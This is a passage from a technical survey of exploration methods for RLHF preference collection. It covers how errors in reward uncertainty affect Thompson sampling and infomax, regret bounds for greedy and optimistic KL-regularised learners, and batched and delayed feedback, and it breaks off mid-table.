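The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used redraws the second response up to 30 times until it differs from the first. The chance that all 30 attempts repeat the first response is 0.95<sup>31</sup> + 0.05<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.20. In about a fifth of queries, the learner therefore falls back on a randomly chosen opponent, which is B only about once in a hundred times. Such a label mostly confirms that A beats an ordinary response. The other four fifths of queries compare A with B, as they should. Redrawing limits the damage from this error, but not from a larger one:

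| Probability given to A (should be 0.5) | Two independent draws disagree | Random opponent after 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | almost never |
| 0.8 | 32% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 73% |

In a small ensemble, a change in one head can raise the fallback rate beyond that in the last row of the table. With ten heads, the learner falls back on a random opponent in 4 percent of queries if nine heads favour A, and in every query if all ten do.

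### Labels on poor responses

If the posterior is too wide, the learner wastes labels on responses that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. In the earlier example with four responses, the first two had estimated rewards of about 2 and the others had estimates of −1. With correct standard deviations, only about 0.6 percent of the comparisons chosen by double Thompson sampling include a poor response. If all the standard deviations are three times too large, 54 percent do. If they are ten times too small, the learner picks the opponent at random in three quarters of its queries.

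Infomax picks the same pair in all three cases, because it ranks pairs by their uncertainty and a common scaling factor hardly changes the ranking. It is more vulnerable to uneven errors, because it favours pairs whose variance is overestimated.

Mistaking noise in human choices for uncertainty about the reward also wastes labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested selecting the comparisons whose predicted probability is closest to 50 percent and found that it did no better than random selection. They suspect that it favoured close calls, where human choices are so noisy that one more label adds little information.

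The rule that Oh and colleagues tested makes the opposite mistake. It selects the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, but those are the pairs whose outcomes the model already predicts most confidently.

### Features that the backbone ignores

Many reward models put a small trainable head on a frozen language model, which turns each prompt and response into a feature vector z. If only the heads vary, each head gives the same reward to any two responses with the same z. Every head then predicts a 50 percent preference between them, so the variance across heads is zero.

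For example, one of two computer programs might contain a subtle bug that the backbone's features do not reflect. A rater who ran both programs would always prefer the one that works, but infomax would rank this pair last because every head would predict a tie. Adding more heads or prior functions would not help, since they all read the same features.

Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this because labels also train their backbone through the main reward head, which can improve the features. Their 100 uncertainty heads still cannot represent uncertainty about the features. They list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

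### Confident errors from a wrong model of the rater

A learner that assumes raters are more consistent than they are can quickly become sure of the wrong answer. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55 percent of the time, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that they prefer A 90 percent of the time or that they prefer B 90 percent of the time. If B wins six of the first ten comparisons, the learner becomes 98.8 percent sure that B is better. If it correctly assumed a 55 percent preference rate for the better option, it would be only 60 percent sure. B wins at least six of ten comparisons about 26 percent of the time, so the learner becomes at least 98.8 percent sure of the wrong answer that often.

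More comparisons of A and B would eventually correct the mistake, but the learner now requests fewer of them. With 30 redraws, 68 percent of its queries fall back on a random opponent. Systematic biases like the one Ghafouri and colleagues found are worse, because more labels do not correct them.

### Responses that never appear

Some labels are of little use even when the posterior is exact, because the best response isn't among the candidates. If the language model writes an excellent answer once in 100 attempts, 16 candidates include at least one 15 percent of the time, and 100 candidates do 63 percent of the time. For an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, the figures are 1.6 and 9.5 percent.

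Asghari and colleagues generate candidate responses by choosing each token from the model's five most likely options. A response that contains a less likely token therefore cannot be a candidate until training moves that token into the top five. Better estimates of reward uncertainty help only indirectly, by improving what the language model learns from each label.

### RewardUQ's comparison of uncertainty methods

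Most studies of preference collection use one uncertainty method without testing alternatives. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common ones on the same data:

- **An ensemble of small heads** trains 20 small networks on the features of a frozen backbone.
- **A LoRA ensemble** trains eight sets of low-rank adjustments, which change all layers of the backbone using few extra parameters.
- **Dropout with DPO** trains a language model by direct preference optimisation, then computes its implied rewards 20 times while randomly switching off units before the final layer.
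- **A Bayesian linear head** puts a normal prior on the weights of one linear head and uses a Laplace approximation to the posterior.

Each method gives a response an estimated reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval r ± βu for a chosen constant β. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If w is the share of correct predictions, C the share that are correct and confident, and E the share that are wrong and confident, the main score is

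$$\frac{C}{w+0.2(1-w)} - \frac{E}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, a percentage point of confident errors hurts about 2.3 times as much as a percentage point of confident correct predictions helps.

The study measures calibration by comparing predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies and by checking whether those frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. The second check detects only uncertainty that is too low, because very wide bounds always pass. The main score counteracts this by rewarding confident correct predictions.

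The study trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and no uncertainty method was best throughout. The two methods with frozen backbones did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than the two methods that train the backbone, as one would expect if the missing features are the problem. Gains in score shrank as model size increased, which the study attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

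The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, despite a simplification that makes its posterior too narrow. The Laplace formula weights each label by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and sets every weight to 1. The correct weight is at most 1/4, so the standard deviations are at most half as large as they should be wherever the data outweigh the prior.

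A high score does not guarantee good queries, because the intervals ignore the correlation between the two rewards. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so an estimated difference of 1 leaves little doubt about which response is better. With β = 2, however, the intervals overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 4. The study also did not use any of the estimates to collect labels or train a language model.

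### Tests with a fixed query rule

An experiment to measure how much the quality of uncertainty estimates matters would vary that quality while keeping the query rule, the candidates and the average predictions the same. Few studies come close to doing this. Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the number of heads under double Thompson sampling, but that can also change the average predictions.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares five approximations on 12 simulated control tasks. Every learner chose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000 by expected information gain, the same quantity U that Melo and colleagues used. The paper's own method is a Kalman filter, which keeps a normal distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after every label. The table scores how quickly each model learned to predict held-out labels:

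| Approximation | Gain over random queries | Kalman filter's lead with chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Markov chain sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |

The benefit of choosing queries depended on the approximation, and dropout gained nothing from it. But how well a method learned from its labels often mattered more. The Kalman filter with random queries scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. The five methods also differ in their average predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

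Good calibration did not guarantee a benefit either. On the one task where the paper measured calibration, the Kalman filter had the lowest error, yet choosing its queries brought almost no gain. Despite the differences between the five kinds of reward model, policies trained on them performed about equally well.

Gleave and Irving measured the quality of the reward uncertainty directly. They fine-tuned an ensemble from one pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a random half of the data. The learner chose 4,096 comparisons to label from a set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Neither a form of Thompson sampling nor picking the comparison with the highest variance across the ensemble beat random selection.

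To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. They could then check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, although the average predictions were well calibrated. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. But in control tasks, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random seeds were enough to produce varied reward functions.

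### The same estimates used for caution

Developers also use reward uncertainty for the opposite purpose, to stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. They subtract a penalty for uncertainty and maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,u(x,y).$$

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes this cautious approach, building uncertainty from ensembles or prompts into policy training. Exploration seeks out uncertain responses that might be good, while the penalty steers the model away from them. An error in u can therefore harm one use and spare the other:

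| Error | Double Thompson sampling | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty too low, reward overestimated | raters see the response and their labels correct the estimate | the model learns to exploit the error |
| Uncertainty too low, reward underestimated | the learner rarely tries the response, so the error persists | little extra harm, since the model would avoid the response anyway |
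| Uncertainty too high, response poor | wasted labels | little harm |
| Uncertainty too high, response excellent | extra labels reveal its quality | the model avoids a good response |

The error in the first row is the most dangerous for training, because optimisation favours responses with overestimated rewards and no rater is there to correct them. Infomax would also miss this error, since it skips pairs that look certain.

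If all the uncertainties are too small by the same factor, a developer can fix the penalty by raising β. Double Thompson sampling has no such constant, so the developer would have to widen the posterior itself.

An error that cancels out in comparisons can still distort the uncertainty penalty. Preference labels do not fix the absolute level of reward, so one head may score all responses to a prompt around 5 while another scores them around −5. This offset does not affect either query rule, but it can hide differences in uncertainty between responses. Suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 5 across heads, and the remaining, independent uncertainty is 0.1 for one response and 1 for another. The total uncertainties are then 5.00 and 5.10, so with β = 1 the penalties differ by only 0.1 instead of 0.9. *RewardUQ* trains its two ensemble methods with a term that pulls each head's rewards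 towards zero, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

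## Whether greedy collection does as well

Double Thompson sampling and infomax need an approximate posterior, and errors in it waste labels. Some theorists argue that RLHF does not need one. Developers already penalise a language model for diverging from its initial version, which keeps its responses random, and that randomness may provide enough exploration.

### The KL-regularized objective

The penalty is a KL divergence from the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the language model before RLHF. For a prompt x, a policy π has the value

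$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A small η means strong regularization. Many papers write β for 1/η. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into J gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac1\eta\log Z(x) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

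Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward, and any other policy has a regret of KL(π, π*)/η.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e<sup>ηr</sup> and Z both lie between 1 and e<sup>η</sup>. The optimal policy for any such reward function therefore gives each response at least e<sup>−η</sup> times its reference probability. Greedy sampling uses the optimal policy for the current reward estimate, so every response that the reference policy can produce always has a positive probability of being sampled.

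In the two-arm example from the first section, with estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, greedy choice never tried the second arm. With a uniform reference policy, greedy sampling tries it 48 percent of the time for η = 1 and 27 percent for η = 10, but only once in 22,000 rounds for η = 100. These rates depend only on the estimates, whereas Thompson sampling's 38 percent also reflected the uncertainty about each arm.

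Regularization also makes small errors in the estimated reward r̂ less costly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the inequality

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big],$$

where π̂ is the optimal policy for r̂, and π′ is the optimal policy for some reward function between r̂ and r. Squared errors typically shrink like 1/t after t labels, and their sum over T rounds grows like log T. In an ordinary bandit, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which is why regret there grows like √T.

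### The greedy guarantee

In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues

1. draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy,
2. obtains a preference label for the pair,
3. fits a reward function to all labels by maximum likelihood, and
4. adopts the optimal policy for that reward function.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1, independent prompts from a single distribution, and a finite class of N reward functions that includes the true one. According to the proof, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after T rounds is at most

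$$4\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The theorem statement abbreviates the dependence on η to e<sup>η</sup>, and d is the eluder dimension, a complexity measure like the one in Feng and Fu's bound. Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as circular ones, with an exponential factor of e<sup>9η</sup> in the proof.

This regret counts only the response from the learner's policy. The rater also reads a response from the reference policy in every round, and if the regret included that response too, it would generally grow in proportion to T.

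In simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling's regret grew at about the same rate as that of optimistic methods but was slightly higher. Even when regret grows at the same rate, there can be large differences in the number of labels needed, such as infomax's advantage over random pairs in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension. For numerical rewards, their bound is of order

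$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

and they extend the result to preferences. The data limit the total squared error under all past policies to about log(NT/δ). Any two policies that greedy sampling might use give a response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e<sup>2η</sup>. The error under the current policy is therefore at most e<sup>2η</sup> times the average error under the past ones.

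### As regularization weakens

The factor 4ηe<sup>2η+1</sup> in the first bound is about 80 for η = 1, 1.2 million for η = 5 and 53 billion for η = 10. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) say that 1/η is between 0.01 and 0.1 in standard implementations, so η is between 10 and 100. The simulations by Wu and colleagues used η no higher than 3. If the reward range is wider than 1, the exponent grows in proportion.

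Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A simple case with numerical rewards suggests that some exponential dependence is real. Suppose the first arm's mean is known to be 0.6. The second arm's true mean is 0.7, but after an unlucky start its estimate is 0.5. With η = 100, greedy sampling takes about 22,000 rounds to try the second arm again, and loses about 0.1 in each of them. The wait grows like e<sup>0.1η</sup>. A posterior draw would favour the second arm much sooner, because its estimate is still uncertain.

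Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the second response from the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, their method would compare the two arms in about half of all rounds. This forced exploration works only if the reference policy often produces good responses.

Optimism can avoid the exponential factor. The KL-UCB algorithm computes its policy from upper confidence bounds on the arms' rewards instead of from the estimates themselves. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that its regret with A arms and numerical rewards is of order

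- ηA log² T if η is at most √(T/A), and
- √(AT log T) if η is larger.

Their lower bounds for any algorithm are smaller than the upper bounds only by logarithmic factors. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, regularization stops making the problem easier than an ordinary bandit once η exceeds about 32.

Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than optimism under strong regularization and a worse one under weak regularization. For numerical rewards, the greedy bound is smaller when e<sup>2η</sup> log T is below d, ignoring constants. Over 10,000 rounds, this requires η below 2.3 if d is 1,000, and below 5.8 if d is a million. So even with a very complex reward model, greedy sampling has the smaller bound only at stronger regularization than developers normally use. But these are upper bounds, and greedy sampling may do much better than its bound.

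### Regret without the KL term

A learner can have logarithmic KL-regularized regret and still lose expected reward in every round, because the target policy π* itself sometimes chooses worse responses. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0. With η = 1, π* chooses the worse one 27 percent of the time, which loses about 2,700 in reward over 10,000 rounds. With η = 5, the loss is about 67. Regret defined by J excludes this loss, but users would notice it.

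Raising η reduces the loss but weakens the greedy guarantee. If the best response has a reference probability of 0.01 and every other response has a reward lower by 1, η must be about 9.2 to reduce the loss to 0.01 per round. At that value, the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound is about 10 billion.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, drops the KL term differently, by using temperature-zero regret. This is the reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward model ranks first instead of the truly best one. It does not count the random responses used to collect labels.

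Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant, however long greedy online collection continues. With a fixed set of comparisons from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Both results require that the learner's class contain the true reward function and that every function in the class separate its best response from the rest by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, any function that ranks the wrong response first fits the labels worse on average than the true function, by at least a fixed amount. The chance that it fits the observed labels best therefore falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected losses have a finite sum.

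The margin is a strong requirement, because a language model can usually phrase its best answer in several equally good ways. Kang defends it by arguing that users cannot reliably distinguish such small differences. But the condition also excludes the class of all linear reward functions with bounded weights, since weights of zero make every response tie.

Kang's simulation used a class of this kind, with six responses and η up to 3, on a problem selected for its clear best responses. Regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. Kang did not test a method that deliberately explores, so the simulation does not show whether exploration would have found the best response sooner.

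The online constant also depends heavily on η. If rewards lie between −B and B, the bound grows like e<sup>8ηB</sup>, which is about 3,000 when ηB = 1. The offline bound has no such factor, because the reference policy collects all the data.

### When the reference policy rarely gives the best response

Kim and colleagues study on-policy DPO, which has no exploration bonus. It repeatedly samples a batch of pairs of responses from the current language model, obtains labels and trains on them. Their coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the sampled responses represent those of the target policy π*, and it can be very large if good responses are rare.

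Suppose R bounds the size of the policy's parameters, and the goal is to get within ε of the target parameters. Under the paper's assumptions, which include bounded rewards, offline DPO needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is a million labels offline and 39,000 on-policy, ignoring constants. On-policy DPO needs fewer labels because each update makes good responses more common, so the next batch is more informative.

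On-policy training still needs a first batch of about C labels, and C can be as large as e<sup>R</sup>, or 485 million for R = 20. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that this first batch is unavoidable for any learner that has to sample from the starting policy, as double Thompson sampling and infomax usually do.

The number of labels need not depend on C if the sampler can produce any response. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to reduce the largest uncertainty about any response. With d features, this needs only about dR²/ε² labels over two rounds. For a language model, however, this would require computing that distribution for every prompt and writing responses that the model would almost never produce.

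Even after good responses have appeared, the learner may compare them with the wrong opponents. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, shown here with specific numbers:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 0.001 |
| Good | 8 | 0.001 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.998 |

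The learner always compares its own response with one from the reference policy, which nearly always produces the bad response. The best and good responses both win more than 99.9 percent of these comparisons, so the labels barely distinguish them. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 in each of the 1,000 rounds after the first. With η = 10, the loss is about 0.93 per round for as long as the learner treats the two responses as equally good.

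Li and Yan use this example against two optimistic methods, XPO and the similar SELM, but the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues chooses pairs in the same way. Once the best and good responses have each beaten the bad one and neither has lost a comparison, maximum likelihood gives both the highest permitted reward. The example is consistent with the greedy theorem, because the theorem's exponential factor is large enough to allow for the loss in this example.

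The problem disappears if the learner draws both responses from its current policy, as in on-policy DPO, because it then compares the best response with the good one about half the time. Double Thompson sampling would also compare them often, since either could have the highest reward in a posterior draw.

### Optimistic bonuses and their repairs

In the simplest form of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), the optimistic method from the first section, the bonus is log Z(x)/η, the highest value of J that any policy could achieve under the fitted reward. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses raises this bonus but changes neither the predicted labels nor the optimal policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that training with this bonus gives the same policies as training without it.

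VPO proper subtracts the average reward under a fixed calibration policy π<sub>cal</sub>. If π<sub>r</sub> is the optimal policy for reward function r, the bonus becomes

$$-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which rewards the learner for avoiding responses that the calibration policy favours. In another of Li and Yan's examples, the calibration policy mostly gives the best of three responses, while the reference policy is uniform. VPO draws both responses from its current policy. If its first comparison happens to omit the best response, the bonus makes that response extremely unlikely, and comparing the other two never corrects this. With probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for about e<sup>ηr<sub>max</sub></sup>/2 rounds, where r<sub>max</sub> is the largest permitted reward. That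 is 11,000 rounds for ηr<sub>max</sub> = 10.

The bonus causes this failure, so the example does not count against greedy sampling. Wu and colleagues' algorithm would include the best response in at least a third of its comparisons.

Li and Yan's own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updates the calibration policy in every round. For a bandit without prompts, the main term in its regret is of order

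$$\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}, \qquad \beta = 1/\eta,$$

apart from factors polynomial in the number of responses, r<sub>max</sub> and log T. Here κ measures how strongly the reference policy may favour a response over one that people clearly prefer. With β = 0.01 and κ = 1,000,000, the exponent of T is 0.502 and κ<sup>β</sup> is only 1.15. With β = 1, the exponent is 2/3 and the factor is a million. The method is therefore suited to weak regularization, where the greedy bounds are least useful.

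*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) also presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose guarantee does not grow exponentially with the range of rewards. This matters when some responses are clearly better than others. If one response beats another 99.9 percent of the time, their rewards differ by 6.9, and e<sup>6.9</sup> is about 1,000.

The fix by Li and colleagues requires the bonus to be larger for responses that earlier policies produced less often. In practice, they substitute the reference policy for the earlier ones. One version penalises the average probability that the new policy gives to reference responses. This takes little compute, but it measures rarity instead of uncertainty, so the bonus does not fade as labels accumulate. The code for VPO, XPO and SELM already uses modified bonuses that fit the new framework, so the proof that the original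 formula fails does not apply to that code.

Li and colleagues tested three versions of their bonus with DPO. The first two rows of the table give win rates against the starting model, with a reward model as the rater. The others give the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts:

| Test | DPO alone | VPO, XPO and SELM | Repaired bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 78.4% | 77.6–79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
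| Llama 3 8B, win rate | 73.1% | 71.6–74.2% | 74.3–75.0% |
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | – | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | – | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | – | 28.2–29.5% |

For the mathematics tests, they trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,000 problems it had failed to solve in two attempts. A program checked the answers, so the labels contained little noise. The gains were largest on the two hardest benchmarks, as one would expect if exploration matters most when the reference policy rarely finds a correct answer. On ordinary prompts, DPO's own randomness worked nearly as well as any of the bonuses. None of these bonuses uses a posterior, so the results do not show how Thompson sampling would compare.

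## Batched, delayed and concurrent collection

Most of the regret bounds so far assume that the learner sees the result of each query before it chooses the next. A company that collects preferences on a large scale cannot work that way, because many raters label at once, their answers come back minutes or days later, and updating a large model after every label would take too much computation. If raters complete 1,000 comparisons an hour and each answer takes three hours to pass quality checks, the learner always has 3,000 comparisons outstanding, and it chooses every new one from a stale posterior that omits their labels.

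Theorists usually study parts of this problem separately:

- In batched learning, the learner commits to a group of queries and sees all the results when the group ends.
- In delayed learning, it makes one query at a time, but each result arrives late, and results may arrive out of order.
- In concurrent learning, several agents act in the same unknown environment at once and share their data. An agent may be halfway through a long series of actions when data from the others arrive.

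### Many queries from one posterior

In the two-arm example from the first section, Thompson sampling pulls the second arm with probability 0.38, so in a batch of 64 pulls from that posterior it would pull the second arm about 24 times and the first about 40 times. An upper confidence bound algorithm would pull the second arm all 64 times, because its limits do not change until results arrive.

Infomax is also deterministic, so if it chose 64 comparisons from the same candidate responses to one prompt, it would choose the same pair 64 times. Double Thompson sampling draws new samples from the posterior for every query, so its pairs vary even though the posterior stays the same.

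A small ensemble limits this variety. Ten heads have at most ten different top-scoring responses to a prompt, which form at most 45 distinct pairs. If all 45 were equally likely, a batch of 64 would contain about 34 different pairs on average. If the heads had only four different top-scoring responses among them, only six pairs would be possible. Some repetition is useful, since a close comparison may need several noisy labels, but the learner cannot use the labels to decide how many repeats are enough until the batch ends.

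### When to end a batch

A long batch is risky early on, when the posterior may favour the wrong action, but much less risky once little uncertainty remains about which action is best. Efficient schemes therefore lengthen batches as data accumulate.

In *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021) end a batch as soon as any arm's total pulls reach the next power of two. If three arms have had 5, 9 and 20 pulls, the batch ends when the first reaches 8, the second 16 or the third 32. Each arm can end only about log₂ T batches in T rounds, so N arms need on the order of N log T batches. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the learner updates at most 140 times instead of 10,000, and the regret bounds are of the same order as with an update every round. The result extends to linear bandits with N arms whose features change from round to round. In simulations, fixed-size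 batches led to more regret than the same number of adaptive batches.

Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, count cycles instead of pulls. A cycle ends when the learner pulls a different arm from the one that started it, so the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 contains two cycles. The batch ends when the number of cycles that include some arm has grown by a factor α. For K arms, this takes at most

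$$1 + K + K\log_\alpha(T/K)$$

batches, or about 111 for 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and α = 2. On any fixed problem, the expected number grows only like K log log T. Once the learner has found the best arm, it rarely pulls another, so each cycle lasts a long time. Regret still grows like log T on a fixed problem, and the learner does not need to know T in advance.

This guarantee does not require an exact posterior. The version in the theorem uses only the first and last reward of each cycle and draws from a normal distribution based on an assumed noise variance of at least 0.8α. For α = 2, the assumed variance is at least 1.6, but a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the learner samples from an over-dispersed distribution.

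*Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a companion paper by the same two researchers, shows that unmodified Thompson sampling keeps its logarithmic regret under any schedule whose batches grow more slowly than exponentially. This includes updating after rounds 1, 4, 9 and 16, but not after rounds 1, 2, 4 and 8. The paper also proposes setting the length of the next batch to one divided by the second-highest selection probability, rounded down. With probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 the batch lasts two rounds, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it lasts 100. The expected number of pulls of the second most likely arm is therefore at most one per batch, and the number of batches grows like log T.

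If the posterior were under-dispersed, this rule would make an overconfident learner wait much longer for the data that could correct it. In the two-arm example, the next batch would last more than 1,200 rounds instead of two if both standard deviations were ten times too small.

Rules that count pulls don't transfer directly to language models, because the learner may never see the same response twice. A more natural trigger would be the amount of information in the batch, as in Hwang and Oh's rule for refreshing an ensemble.

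### Why a fixed batch size adds a fixed cost

Åkerblom, Chen and Haghir Chehreghani (2023), in *Online Learning of Energy Consumption for Navigation of Electric Vehicles*, analyse batches of a constant size K. A vehicle repeatedly chooses a route made up of road segments, each with an unknown average energy use. If there are A segments and the vehicle makes T trips, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is of order

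$$AK + A\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The cost of batching is the added term AK, which does not grow with T except through logarithms. With batches of 64, it is smaller than the other term after 4,096 trips.

A stale posterior is still the exact posterior for the data it includes. Given those data, the sampled route and the truly best route have the same distribution, so the posterior-sampling identity holds throughout the batch. The learner is merely more uncertain than it would be with the missing results. For a segment with n observations at the start of a batch and n′ at the end, the excess uncertainty is at most about

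$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}.$$

Each batch starts with the count at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel when these differences are added up. The sum is at most 1 per segment, however many batches there are. Multiplying by K trips per batch and A segments gives a bound of AK.

Approximation error behaves differently. Missing data eventually arrive, but a constant error in the sampling distribution can add regret in every round.

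The same bound covers a fleet of K vehicles that share their data after every trip. If each makes T trips, total regret is of order AK + A√(KT), so regret per vehicle falls as the fleet grows. *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives a less favourable finite-time Bayesian bound for N parallel agents, with a penalty of √N because all of them may act on the same poor policy before the next update.

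Åkerblom and colleagues also considered a general method for delays, which repeats the chosen route until a result arrives and queues any surplus results for later. This adds regret of K times the number of possible routes, which can be exponential in the number of segments. Thompson sampling avoids that factor because results from one route also improve estimates for other routes that share a segment. Similarly, training a reward model on one response also changes its predictions for others.

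### Late and missing feedback

With delays, the simplest approach is to update the posterior whenever a result arrives and otherwise carry on. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, prove that this works for arms that either succeed or fail. Let d<sub>i</sub>(q) be the number of rounds within which a share q of the results from arm i arrive. For two arms with a fixed difference in mean reward, regret is of order

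$$\log T\left(\frac1{q_1}+\frac1{q_2}\right) + d_1(q_1) + d_2(q_2)$$

for any choice of q₁ and q₂. If every result takes d rounds, setting both to 1 shows that the delay adds a cost proportional to d. If half of the results arrive within 20 rounds and the rest never arrive, setting both to 1/2 doubles the logarithmic term and adds about 40, ignoring constants. Late results therefore add to the bound, while lost results multiply its main term.

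The logarithmic term also depends on the difference Δ between the arms' means. Wu and Wager summarise this term as proportional to 1/Δ, but the explicit bound in their theorem contains 1/Δ². The delay term in their bound grows in proportion to the number of arms, whereas the bound for an algorithm that eliminates arms grows only with the logarithm of that number. In simulations with up to 20 arms, however, Thompson sampling matched or outperformed methods designed for delays.

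The theorem allows delays to differ between arms, but not to depend on the result. Labelling could violate this condition. If raters returned "the first response is better" sooner than the opposite answer, the early labels would be biased towards that answer, and a learner that ignored the missing labels would overestimate how often the first response is better.

Kuang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study delays in reinforcement learning. The learner sees nothing from an episode until τ episodes later, where τ is random and very long delays are exponentially rare. In linear Markov decision processes with d features and H steps per episode, the worst-case regret over T steps is of order

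$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T} + d^2H^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

apart from logarithms. The cost is again additive. In the proof, missing episodes matter in proportion to the squared uncertainty about the states and actions visited, and these squares add up to only about d log K over K episodes.

The added term can still be large. With ten features, ten steps and an average delay of 50 episodes, it is 500,000, and the main term takes 25,000 episodes to reach that size. At that point each term is twice the maximum possible regret, so the bound becomes useful only much later. For delays with an arbitrary distribution, Kuang and colleagues give a rough bound whose main term is 1/q times as large, where q is the share of episodes that arrive within a chosen time.

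This theorem also covers a version that draws its weights approximately, by Langevin sampling, with a bound of the same order. In a linear model, the Langevin samples are normally distributed, so their covariance can be compared directly with the widened posterior's in the proof. To ensure optimism, the learner takes the highest value from M draws. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula for M gives about 1,100, but the experiments used two. Even so, both versions performed well with average delays of up to 50 episodes, and with delays from a distribution that has no finite mean. In the last test, an optimistic method did much worse.

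### Agents that share data

Suppose many agents explore the same environment in parallel and share each observation immediately. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that efficient exploration then requires three properties. Adaptivity means that agents use new data as soon as they arrive. Commitment means that an agent carries through a plan that takes several steps to reveal anything. Diversity means that different agents explore different possibilities. The obvious extensions of methods for a single agent each lack one of these:

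| Method | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity |
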